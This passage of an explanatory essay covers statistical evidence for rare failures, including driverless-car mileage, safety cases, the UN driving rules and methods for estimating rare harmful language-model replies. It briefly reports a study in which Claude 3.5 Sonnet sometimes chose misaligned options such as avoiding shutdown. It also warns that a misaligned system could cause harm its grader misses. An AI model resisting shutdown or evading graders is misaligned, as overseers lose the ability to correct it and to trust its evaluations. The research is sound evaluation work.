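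A vendor can reduce the danger by releasing each update to a few shops first and by capping total payments across all shops. A certificate for the whole fleet could then limit how many shops may fail on the same day. Evidence for that limit would have to come from observing many shops together, because even a million tests of one copy would not show whether shops tend to fail at the same time.

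## Why direct testing cannot reach very rare failures

The refund certificate allows one serious failure in 100,000 requests, or about 36 a year at 10,000 requests a day. A cautious shop might prefer a limit of one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets that limit, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 million requests in a row without a serious failure, or 300 days of the shop's traffic.

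The general argument that testing can't establish such limits has three premises:

1. Some failures must be so rare that nobody could feasibly run enough tests to rule out a higher rate.
2. A run of n tests without a failure supports a limit of about 3/n and nothing lower.
3. No other evidence can supply the missing confidence.

The 3/n rule follows from arithmetic and holds whenever the tests are independent. The acceptable failure rate and the other kinds of evidence that count depend on the system.

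### How rare the failures must be

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an urban train processor whose probability of failure had to be below one in a trillion per hour. They also defend aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that limit leaves about a 10% probability of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The aviation limit excluded software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable when everything else has a numerical target.

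Many systems don't need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot would reduce the risk. A shop that accepts one serious failure in 100,000 requests needs to see only 30 days of traffic without one.

The required rate also depends on scale. To show with 95% confidence that a system will average less than one failure over some amount of use, a tester needs three times that amount of use without a failure. The vendor with 500 shops handles 3 million requests in about 14 hours, but one failure in a million would still mean five a day. To show that serious failures average less than one a year in total, the vendor would have to run all 500 shops for three years without one.

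Testing is much better at refuting a claim of extreme reliability than at confirming one. If the agent averages one serious failure per 10,000 requests, three days of traffic have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argued that even celebrated AI systems of the time failed orders of magnitude more often than certified critical systems. A system that far from its target will fail the test quickly.

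### Testing many copies at once

Testing many copies of a system in parallel shortens the wait for a very rare failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Few projects could afford more than ten copies of the systems Butler and Finelli had in mind.

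Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper. If each request takes a minute, 1,000 copies can process 3 million requests in 50 hours. Butler and Finelli recognise an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. Their example, with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, would take 16 days to test. The exception doesn't help with flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but a refund agent comes closer to qualifying.

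The shop would still need 3 million different requests, because rerunning old ones adds little. At five minutes per request, clerks would need 250,000 hours to grade them. A program could check for some failures much faster, for example by comparing each payee with the customer on the order, but that comparison wouldn't detect cases where the agent had opened the wrong order.

### What a clean record predicts

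Littlewood and Strigini also ask what anyone can conclude from a period without failures. If every failure rate was equally likely before the test, then after n clean requests the chance that the next m will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 days without a failure, the shop can be 99.7% sure of avoiding one the next day and 91% sure of avoiding one for the next month. The chance of another 300 days without a failure is only about 50%, and the chance of another 3,000 is 9%. A clean record supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the record itself.

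The calculation assumes that neither the agent nor the requests change. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much damage a bad repair could do, and no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without the repair causing a failure. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions on day 299, it can't add one more day and claim 300 days.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

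In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its developer would need 275 million miles of driving without a death, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

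Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

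| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies that Waymo had about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is at least 86% if the human figure is right. Individual cities provide much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

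The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's summary.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) adds independent evidence from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less common. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because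 only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Direct evidence therefore now exists for injury crashes, and for serious injuries and deaths combined, but not yet for deaths alone. Waymo's table has no separate figure for deaths, and at the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would have led to only about three. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads.

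Waymo's record shows that extensive use can eventually provide evidence that once seemed out of reach. But the company collected that evidence by putting driverless cars on public roads, so none of it could inform the decision to put them there. Waymo doesn't use these comparisons to decide whether a new software release is safe enough.

### Evidence beyond the tests

Before release, a developer could try to extrapolate from the faults it has already found and fixed, using a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough for their example, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

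Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Developers fix those early and spend longer and longer looking for the rest. In one control system, increasing the average time between failures 3.6-fold took almost 12 times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

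Another approach is to have separate teams each write a version of the software, then have the versions vote on the output. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* finds clear evidence that this can make a system more reliable than a single version. But claiming an extremely low failure rate requires knowing how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish this for extremely reliable systems, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

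Design evidence is stronger where engineers can make a failure impossible. The shop could let its payment software send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Like the payment cap, this rule is ordinary code outside the model, and engineers might be able to prove it correct. A fraudster could then not redirect a refund to his own account, whatever he wrote to the agent. But if the agent opened the wrong order, the money would still go to another customer. More generally, *Design for Validation*, by NASA's Johnson and Butler, argues that formal verification is practical only for systems designed to allow it.

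Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no method could validate extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software, though they accepted that combining several kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than testing alone. Their conclusion applies at least as strongly to language models, because nobody can yet derive a model's behaviour from its design.

### A prior that assumes the worst

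If design evidence gives some confidence, a certifier needs a way to combine it with test results. Bayesian statistics can do this, but an ordinary prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no expert can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to driverless cars, needs only one or two statements that experts can defend. The certifier then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

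Suppose engineers have studied the refund agent's safeguards and are 90% sure that its serious-failure rate is at most one in 10 million. The shop wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no more than one in a million. In the least favourable case, the whole 90% sits at exactly one in 10 million, the highest rate the engineers' statement allows. The other 10% sits just above one in a million, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of surviving the test. If θ is the engineers' confidence, ε the rate they believe the agent achieves and b the limit, then after n clean requests

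confidence that the rate is at most b ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With these figures, the shop needs about 830,000 clean requests, or 83 days instead of 300. The result changes sharply with the engineers' initial confidence.

| Initial confidence in one in 10 million | Clean requests needed | Days of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 571 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 327 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 173 |
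| 90% | 830,000 | 83 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

Critics can fairly object that the prior largely determines the result. Engineers who start with 95% confidence need no tests, while those who start with 50% need more than the zero-failure rule requires. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the engineers don't specify, but it accepts their 90% without checking it. That figure is their confidence in a failure rate ten times lower than the one the shop wants to prove, and there is no long record of similar agents to support it.

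The method also handles failures poorly. After one serious failure, the least favourable prior places the engineers' 90% confidence on a failure rate of zero. The failure has ruled out that rate, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the engineers would also have to state how low the rate could plausibly be.

Conservative Bayesian inference is still useful because it shows how much a claim depends on judgement. A certifier could publish the whole table and let buyers decide which row to believe. If testing is feasible only in the row that starts at 90%, the certifier should ask for the evidence behind that figure.

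### Safety arguments and the UN driving rules

Regulators of driverless cars have chosen to assess that kind of evidence directly. A safety case, or safety argument, explains in a structured way why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, design evidence or records from use. *Assessing a Safety Case*, a paper from April 2026, proposes judging the case from the bottom up, by how well the evidence supports each claim.

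The refund agent shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Suppose the shop claims that fewer than one request in a million results in paying the wrong customer. It can split this into two claims: the agent picks the wrong customer on fewer than one request in 10,000, and a separate check blocks at least 99% of the resulting payments. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each claim, the shop can support the first with about 37,000 requests, or four days of traffic, in which the agent never picks the wrong customer. To support the second, it needs 368 wrong payments, all blocked by the check.

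An agent this reliable would make 368 such mistakes only after about 3.7 million requests, so the tester has to invent them. The confidence that direct testing can't provide then depends on the assumption that the check blocks real mistakes as reliably as invented ones. Four days of testing can't confirm this assumption, though experts can examine it.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. They must support their case that the vehicle is safe with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that their simulations and other test environments are credible. Once the vehicles are in use, manufacturers must monitor and report on their performance, and each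 vehicle must record safety data.

The rules require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They don't set a maximum crash rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the draft's approach with one based on explicit performance metrics. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

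There are two sets of rules with different legal effects. Countries have to implement the global technical regulation through their own national procedures. UN Regulation No. 185 covers formal approval of vehicles, and participating countries recognise each other's approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal notice for Regulation 185, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

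Countries are already discussing its gaps. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements with no matching instructions for assessing them. A Japanese paper raises the problem of cars in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a car's behaviour or trace the cause of a crash. This difficulty also makes it harder to argue from design evidence that a rare failure won't happen.

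Monitoring can correct a mistaken safety case, but only after some exposure to the risk. If the refund agent's true rate of serious failures were one in 100,000 instead of the claimed one in a million, the shop would see its first serious failure after about ten days on average. If the true rate were two in a million, the first would take about 50 days on average, and it would be only weak evidence that the claimed rate was wrong.

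## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A certifier who can't wait for 3 million requests without a serious failure can try to learn more from each test by concentrating on cases that are likely to fail, extrapolating from near misses, or calculating with the model's internal probabilities. Each method needs fewer tests because it relies on an assumption. If the evidence for that assumption is strong enough, the result can support a certificate. Otherwise, it can support only a warning.

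### Oversampling the dangerous requests

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person only when two customers share a name, and such requests make up 0.1% of the shop's traffic. A tester draws 2,995 of them at random, and the agent handles them all without a serious failure. By the zero-failure rule, its serious-failure rate on these requests is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Its rate on all requests is therefore below

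0.1% × 0.1% = one in a million

The method reduces the work of running and grading tests, but not the wait for new cases. The shop receives about ten such requests a day, so collecting 2,995 of them takes 300 days, as long as collecting 3 million ordinary ones. The tester can avoid the wait by using last year's records, which contain about 3,650 suitable requests. The tester can also take ordinary requests and add a second customer with the same name to a copy of the database, but the result then applies to real requests only if the constructed requests are equally difficult.

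The conclusion also assumes that serious failures occur only on requests involving shared names. Suppose the agent also pays a stranger on one in 50,000 of the other requests, perhaps when a customer forwards someone else's email. The overall rate is then at least 20 in a million, and tests on shared names will not reveal these additional failures. Testing the other requests directly brings back the original problem of needing too many tests. If the tester adds 30,000 of them and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for all requests is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed limit.

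Past failures can give some evidence. If 20 earlier wrong payments all involved shared names, then with 95% confidence at most 14% of such failures have another cause. That would raise the limit only from 1 to about 1.2 in a million. But those 20 failures would have come from clerks or an earlier agent, and the new agent may fail in other ways. The shop can get better support from a rule in its payment software that blocks any automatic payment unless the customer's login, the order and the card all belong to the same account.

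Oversampling can therefore support a certificate, provided the certificate states the assumption and the evidence for it. The 0.1% figure also needs evidence. If the program that counts shared names misses misspelled ones, and the true rate is 0.2% of requests, the limit doubles.

### Importance sampling

Oversampling raises the chance of selecting a whole class of requests. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, can change the chance of each possible outcome separately and then correct for each change with a weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model's replies to estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to one fixed query.

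Instead of sampling from the model itself, they sample from an altered copy, which gives harmful replies much more often but otherwise stays close to the original. Let p(x) be the probability that the original gives the reply x, and q(x) the probability that the copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 if not. From k replies by the copy, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

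Each reply is weighted by p/q, where p is its probability under the original and q is its probability under the copy. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the copy gives it 10% of the time. In 500 replies from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Those weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 500 replies from the original instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

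Angell and colleagues first showed why a few replies per query are not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most probable reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times with the usual randomness. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

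In their main comparison, Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 replies by the altered copies mostly agreed with reference estimates from 10,000 replies by each original model. Across all their experiments, including tests for flattery and invented facts, their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

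The reference is imprecise for rare events. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out every query that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 samples. It therefore tests the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000, while a certificate for serious failures may require estimates down to one in a million. The method produces smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one query to Phi-4, but nobody has checked them by direct sampling.

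The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability, as long as the copy can produce every reply that the original can. An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful reply once in 100,000 times and a second kind once in 10,000 times. The copy gives the first kind 10% of the time, but the second only as often as the original does. A tester who draws 1,000 replies from the copy has a 90% chance of seeing none of the second kind. The estimate will then be about one in 100,000, when the true figure is 11 in 100,000. It will also look precise, because it comes from about 100 harmful replies. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate will be about 100 in 100,000 or more, which brings the average up to the true value.

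Overestimates are easier to limit than underestimates. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. If a tester estimates a failure probability of one in 10,000, the true probability is above one in 200,000 with 95% confidence, assuming the judge is right. A high estimate can therefore justify refusing a certificate.

To grant a certificate, the tester would have to know that the copy gives every harmful reply much more often than the original does. If the copy gave each one at least 1,000 times as often, 2,995 harmless replies from it would establish an upper limit of one in a million on the original's rate of harmful replies. This argument depends on the word "every", as the argument about shared names depended on "only", but "every" is harder to justify because nobody can list all the harmful replies a model might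 give.

Even a perfect estimate would apply to only a single query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

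They also used 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries closely resembled several they had measured, while a shop's next customer may ask something that closely resembles none of them.

The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, so an outside certifier can't apply it to a proprietary model without the developer's cooperation.

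### Extrapolating from near misses

An agent can pass a test on two requests even if it would fail one of them once in ten attempts and the other once in a billion. A tester who measures these probabilities learns much more from each request than one who records only that the agent passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries than they have tested.

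They first measure the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score belongs to roughly a one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest to a one-in-100 query. If a share 1/n of queries have a score of at least ψ, the method assumes that for the highest scores

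ln(1/n) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, predicts such a straight line for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

In terms of p, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is two thirds in this invented example.

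| How rare the query is | Its failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures and would have had no reason to expect the results in the last two rows.

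Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and they measured how likely other models were to reveal harmful information. In most of these experiments, they used the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without sampling whole replies. In the second, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option, such as avoiding being shut down, in multiple-choice questions.

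The table converts their average errors, which they report on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Task | What they forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information, one exact sentence | Highest probability for any query | 50-fold |
| Harmful information, one exact sentence | Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold |
| Harmful information, one keyword | Share of queries above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold |
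| Harmful information, keyword anywhere in a sampled reply | Highest probability for any query | 1.5-fold |
| Misaligned choices | Highest probability for any system prompt | 1.1-fold |
| Misaligned choices | Share of system prompts that lead to one | 11-fold |

The small errors in the fourth and fifth rows are less impressive than they look, because a probability already close to 100% leaves little room for a large error. On the multiple-choice questions where no test prompt had reached 50%, the typical error was about 1.5-fold.

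For harmful information, forecasts did best when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. In that setting, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings. The 72% figure and the typical error of 50-fold together imply that the remaining 28% of forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Over all settings, 34% of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a rival method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest. Even 34% is too high for a certificate with 95% confidence, whose limit may be too low at most 5% of the time. A certifier could multiply each forecast by a safety margin, chosen so that 95% of earlier forecasts would have been high enough. The margin would have to be calculated from forecasts on tasks like the one under test, and nobody has published such forecasts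 for refunds.

The fitted line also describes only the kind of failure that produced the ten highest scores. If those ten refund requests all involve shared names, the forecast will miss a fault in currency conversion that affects one request in 50,000. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test queries from the same source as the later ones. They acknowledge that real attackers would adapt their queries. The method can still give a developer who has seen no failures a valuable warning that a larger launch will probably cause some.

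### Low-probability estimation

Angell and colleagues kept the query fixed and studied the randomness of the reply. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead studied random inputs to a model that always gives its most probable output. They call their problem low-probability estimation. The task is to find the probability that the output has a certain property, given an exact description of how inputs are generated, even when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

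Wu and Hilton worked with small language models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, from eight sources such as Python code or Spanish text. A model "failed" if it chose one particular token as its next output. To find the true probabilities of failure, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

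Some of the methods use importance sampling. They search for input strings that lead to the chosen token, then weight the results to correct for the search. Others record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without searching for failures. They fit a distribution to these recordings and calculate how much of it lies in the region where the failure would occur. The best method in this second group splits each recorded state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

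Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach, because a search for failing inputs may find none. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate if all codes are equally likely. A refund agent with a fault triggered by only one obscure phrase would pose the same difficulty, because a search that never finds the phrase gives an estimate of zero.

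Zero estimates also make it hard to compare methods. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite if p̂ is zero. They avoided the infinities by adjusting each method's estimates, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a certifier would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, propose a score that needs no such adjustment:

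loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and above that the penalty for underestimating is larger. With α = 2, which gives Wu and Hilton's formula if ε is zero, the loss for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the loss for one ten times too high. With α = 2.5, the ratio is about 22.

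Parulekar and Liu compared the recombination method with their own new method, and which performed better depended on the choice of α. The new method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be divided into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts from a collection of internal states, keeps those closest to the failure, makes slightly changed copies of them and repeats. It then estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the shares of states that get through each step.

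When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. The methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest events.

A certifier would normally want α above 1.5, because an underestimate can put a dangerous agent into use, while an overestimate only delays a safe one. But a method that usually overestimates does not give an upper limit with a stated confidence, and Parulekar and Liu say that theirs is not a certification method. It can't yet provide even a useful warning about a commercial system, because they too tested it only on models of one to four layers, using random strings of tokens, which customers would not send.

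Wu and Hilton hope that developers will eventually train models to lower the estimated probability of a failure. A developer who did so could no longer offer that estimate as independent evidence, just as they couldn't offer the model's score on a test it had trained on.

### Proven lower bounds

The other methods produce estimates, but Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. All possible replies therefore form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and the probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities along its path.

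Their program explores a small part of this tree, starting with the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When a partial reply is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a total and stops exploring that branch, since every continuation counts as harmful too. Suppose it has found two harmful openings on separate branches, one with a probability of 3 in 10 million and the other 1 in 10 million. The true probability of harm is then at least 4 in 10 million. Finding more harmful branches raises this lower bound. If the program chooses its branches badly, the bound will be too low to be useful, but it will still be correct.

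In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the program generated about 1,000 tokens and proved a lower bound of 4.3 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful reply. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful replies and gave a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 5.2%. The upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower bound, partly because 1,000 tokens make only a few dozen complete replies.

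A lower bound on the probability of failure can prove that a model doesn't qualify for a certificate, but not that it does. If the maximum allowed probability for this prompt were one in 10 million, the model would certainly have failed. If the maximum were one in a million, the result wouldn't show whether the model passed, because the true probability could be just above the lower bound or thousands of times higher.

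In principle, the same tree could also provide a proven upper limit on the probability of a harmful reply, by treating every unexplored branch as harmful. To prove a limit of one in a million, the program would have to find complete, harmless replies that together account for 99.9999% of the probability. This is infeasible for long replies. If the most probable token has an 80% chance at each of 100 steps, even the most likely reply has a probability of only about two in 10 billion. The method would be feasible for an agent that can only answer "approve", "refuse" or "ask a clerk", but the limit would still apply only to one request in one exact wording.

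Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model cannot be certified for safety. That follows only if certification requires a failure rate of zero. If a small failure rate is permitted, the certifier has to compare the bound with that rate. To certify the model for a shop's whole traffic, the certifier also has to account for how often customers send the prompt.

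The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In three of the four published experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list, so even a refusal that mentioned one of the terms would have counted.

### Single replies and whole tasks

All of these methods depend on a grader, whose mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. Then about 99% of the flagged replies will be good, and the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. Importance sampling can make this worse. A reply that the original and the altered copy give equally often has a weight of one, so one false alarm on such a reply among 1,000 samples adds one in 1,000 to the estimate.

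Missed failures are more dangerous because they produce a low estimate that nobody has a reason to question. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a judge doesn't detect.

The test requests also have to match those the agent receives in use. A tester could replay real requests from the shop's records and use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability for each. This would give precise estimates for the sampled requests but would not help to find others on which the agent fails. If the agent fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none. Every estimate could then be correct and their average would still be far too low.

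Most of the results concern single replies, and some concern only single tokens. Jones and colleagues come closest to studying actions, but their models only chose between two written options and didn't carry them out. Harm from the refund agent may depend on a combination of several steps.

Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending importance sampling to conversations, but they have not tested it. A simulated user supplies the messages between the model's replies, and the weights of the replies are multiplied together. If each reply can double or halve the weight, the weights after 20 replies can range from about one millionth to one million. A few conversations may then determine the estimate, and the tester will need many more samples for a stable one.

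For now, the shop can use these methods to check the assumption behind its oversampling, that wrong payments come only from shared names. A tester can measure the probability of a wrong payment for several thousand past requests. If some of the highest values occur where no two customers share a name, the assumption is false, and the tester has to add those requests to the dangerous class and repeat the test before the certifier can rely on the limit of one in a million.

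## When a certificate stops being valid

A performance certificate is based on a past test, but the shop uses it to predict next month's failure rate. That prediction can be wrong because the tasks, the system or its surroundings have changed, or because people have adapted to the agent or attacked it.

| What changes | Example at the shop | What could restore the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | After Christmas, disputes rise from 5% to 10% of requests | Reweighting the old results, if each kind of request is as hard as before |
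| System | The supplier replaces the model | A test of the new version |
| Surroundings | A new law gives customers 60 days to return goods instead of 30 | A new answer key and a new test |
| People's behaviour | Fraudsters share a wording that gets false claims paid | A fix and a security test, since the old sample contained no such requests |

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated changes of this kind for models that sort users' requests by purpose and accept only the ones they are confident about. The usual target was for at least 90% of accepted requests to be sorted correctly. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, that share fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new mix of requests raised it to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

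They also changed how often the models were right while keeping the requests the same, as a new returns law would. Reweighting can't correct for this because the mix of requests doesn't reflect the change. After a mild change, recalibrating on freshly graded cases met the target again, but only by cutting the share of requests accepted by about half. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system accepted no requests.

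### How far the failure rate can rise

The earlier limit on changes in benchmark accuracy applies here too. Its distance d, the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of tasks, is called total variation distance. The requests that the agent fails on are one such set, so

failure rate now ≤ certified limit + d

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for software that looks for AI-written text. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) applies the same inequality to people who adapt to a classifier.

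Suppose the certificate limits wrong amounts to 1%, and d is 5%. Before the change, the agent got up to 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests wrong. In the worst case, 500 requests that it used to settle correctly are replaced by 500 that it always gets wrong. It could then fail on up to 600 requests a day, so the guaranteed limit rises from 1% to 6%.

Ordinary drift rarely does that much harm. In the earlier example of disputes rising from 5% to 10% of requests, d is also 5%, but the failure rate rises by less than one percentage point. OpenAI likewise found that changes in users' prompts between releases would have made its forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

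Attackers, however, look for requests that make the system fail. If fraudsters send 50 requests a day and every one causes a serious failure, d is only 0.5%, but the serious-failure rate rises by the full 0.5 percentage points, from one in 100,000 to about 500 in 100,000.

For rare failures, the bound is too weak to be useful.

| Certified limit | Guarantee if d is 5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6-fold |
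| 0.1% | 5.1% | 51-fold |
| One in 100,000 | 5.001% | about 5,000-fold |

To be sure that a limit of one in 100,000 has at most doubled, the shop would have to know that d is at most one in 100,000. To rule out even one new kind of request at that frequency, it would have to check about 300,000 requests, as many as it needs to test the original claim.

Larger distances are hard to measure too. Two samples of customers' emails have almost no emails in common, so a direct comparison would put the distance near 100%. Sorting the emails into kinds gives a usable figure, but it can only understate the distance, because it misses changes within each kind. The distance also has to cover the right answers, because after the new returns law the agent could fail more often even if customers sent exactly the same emails.

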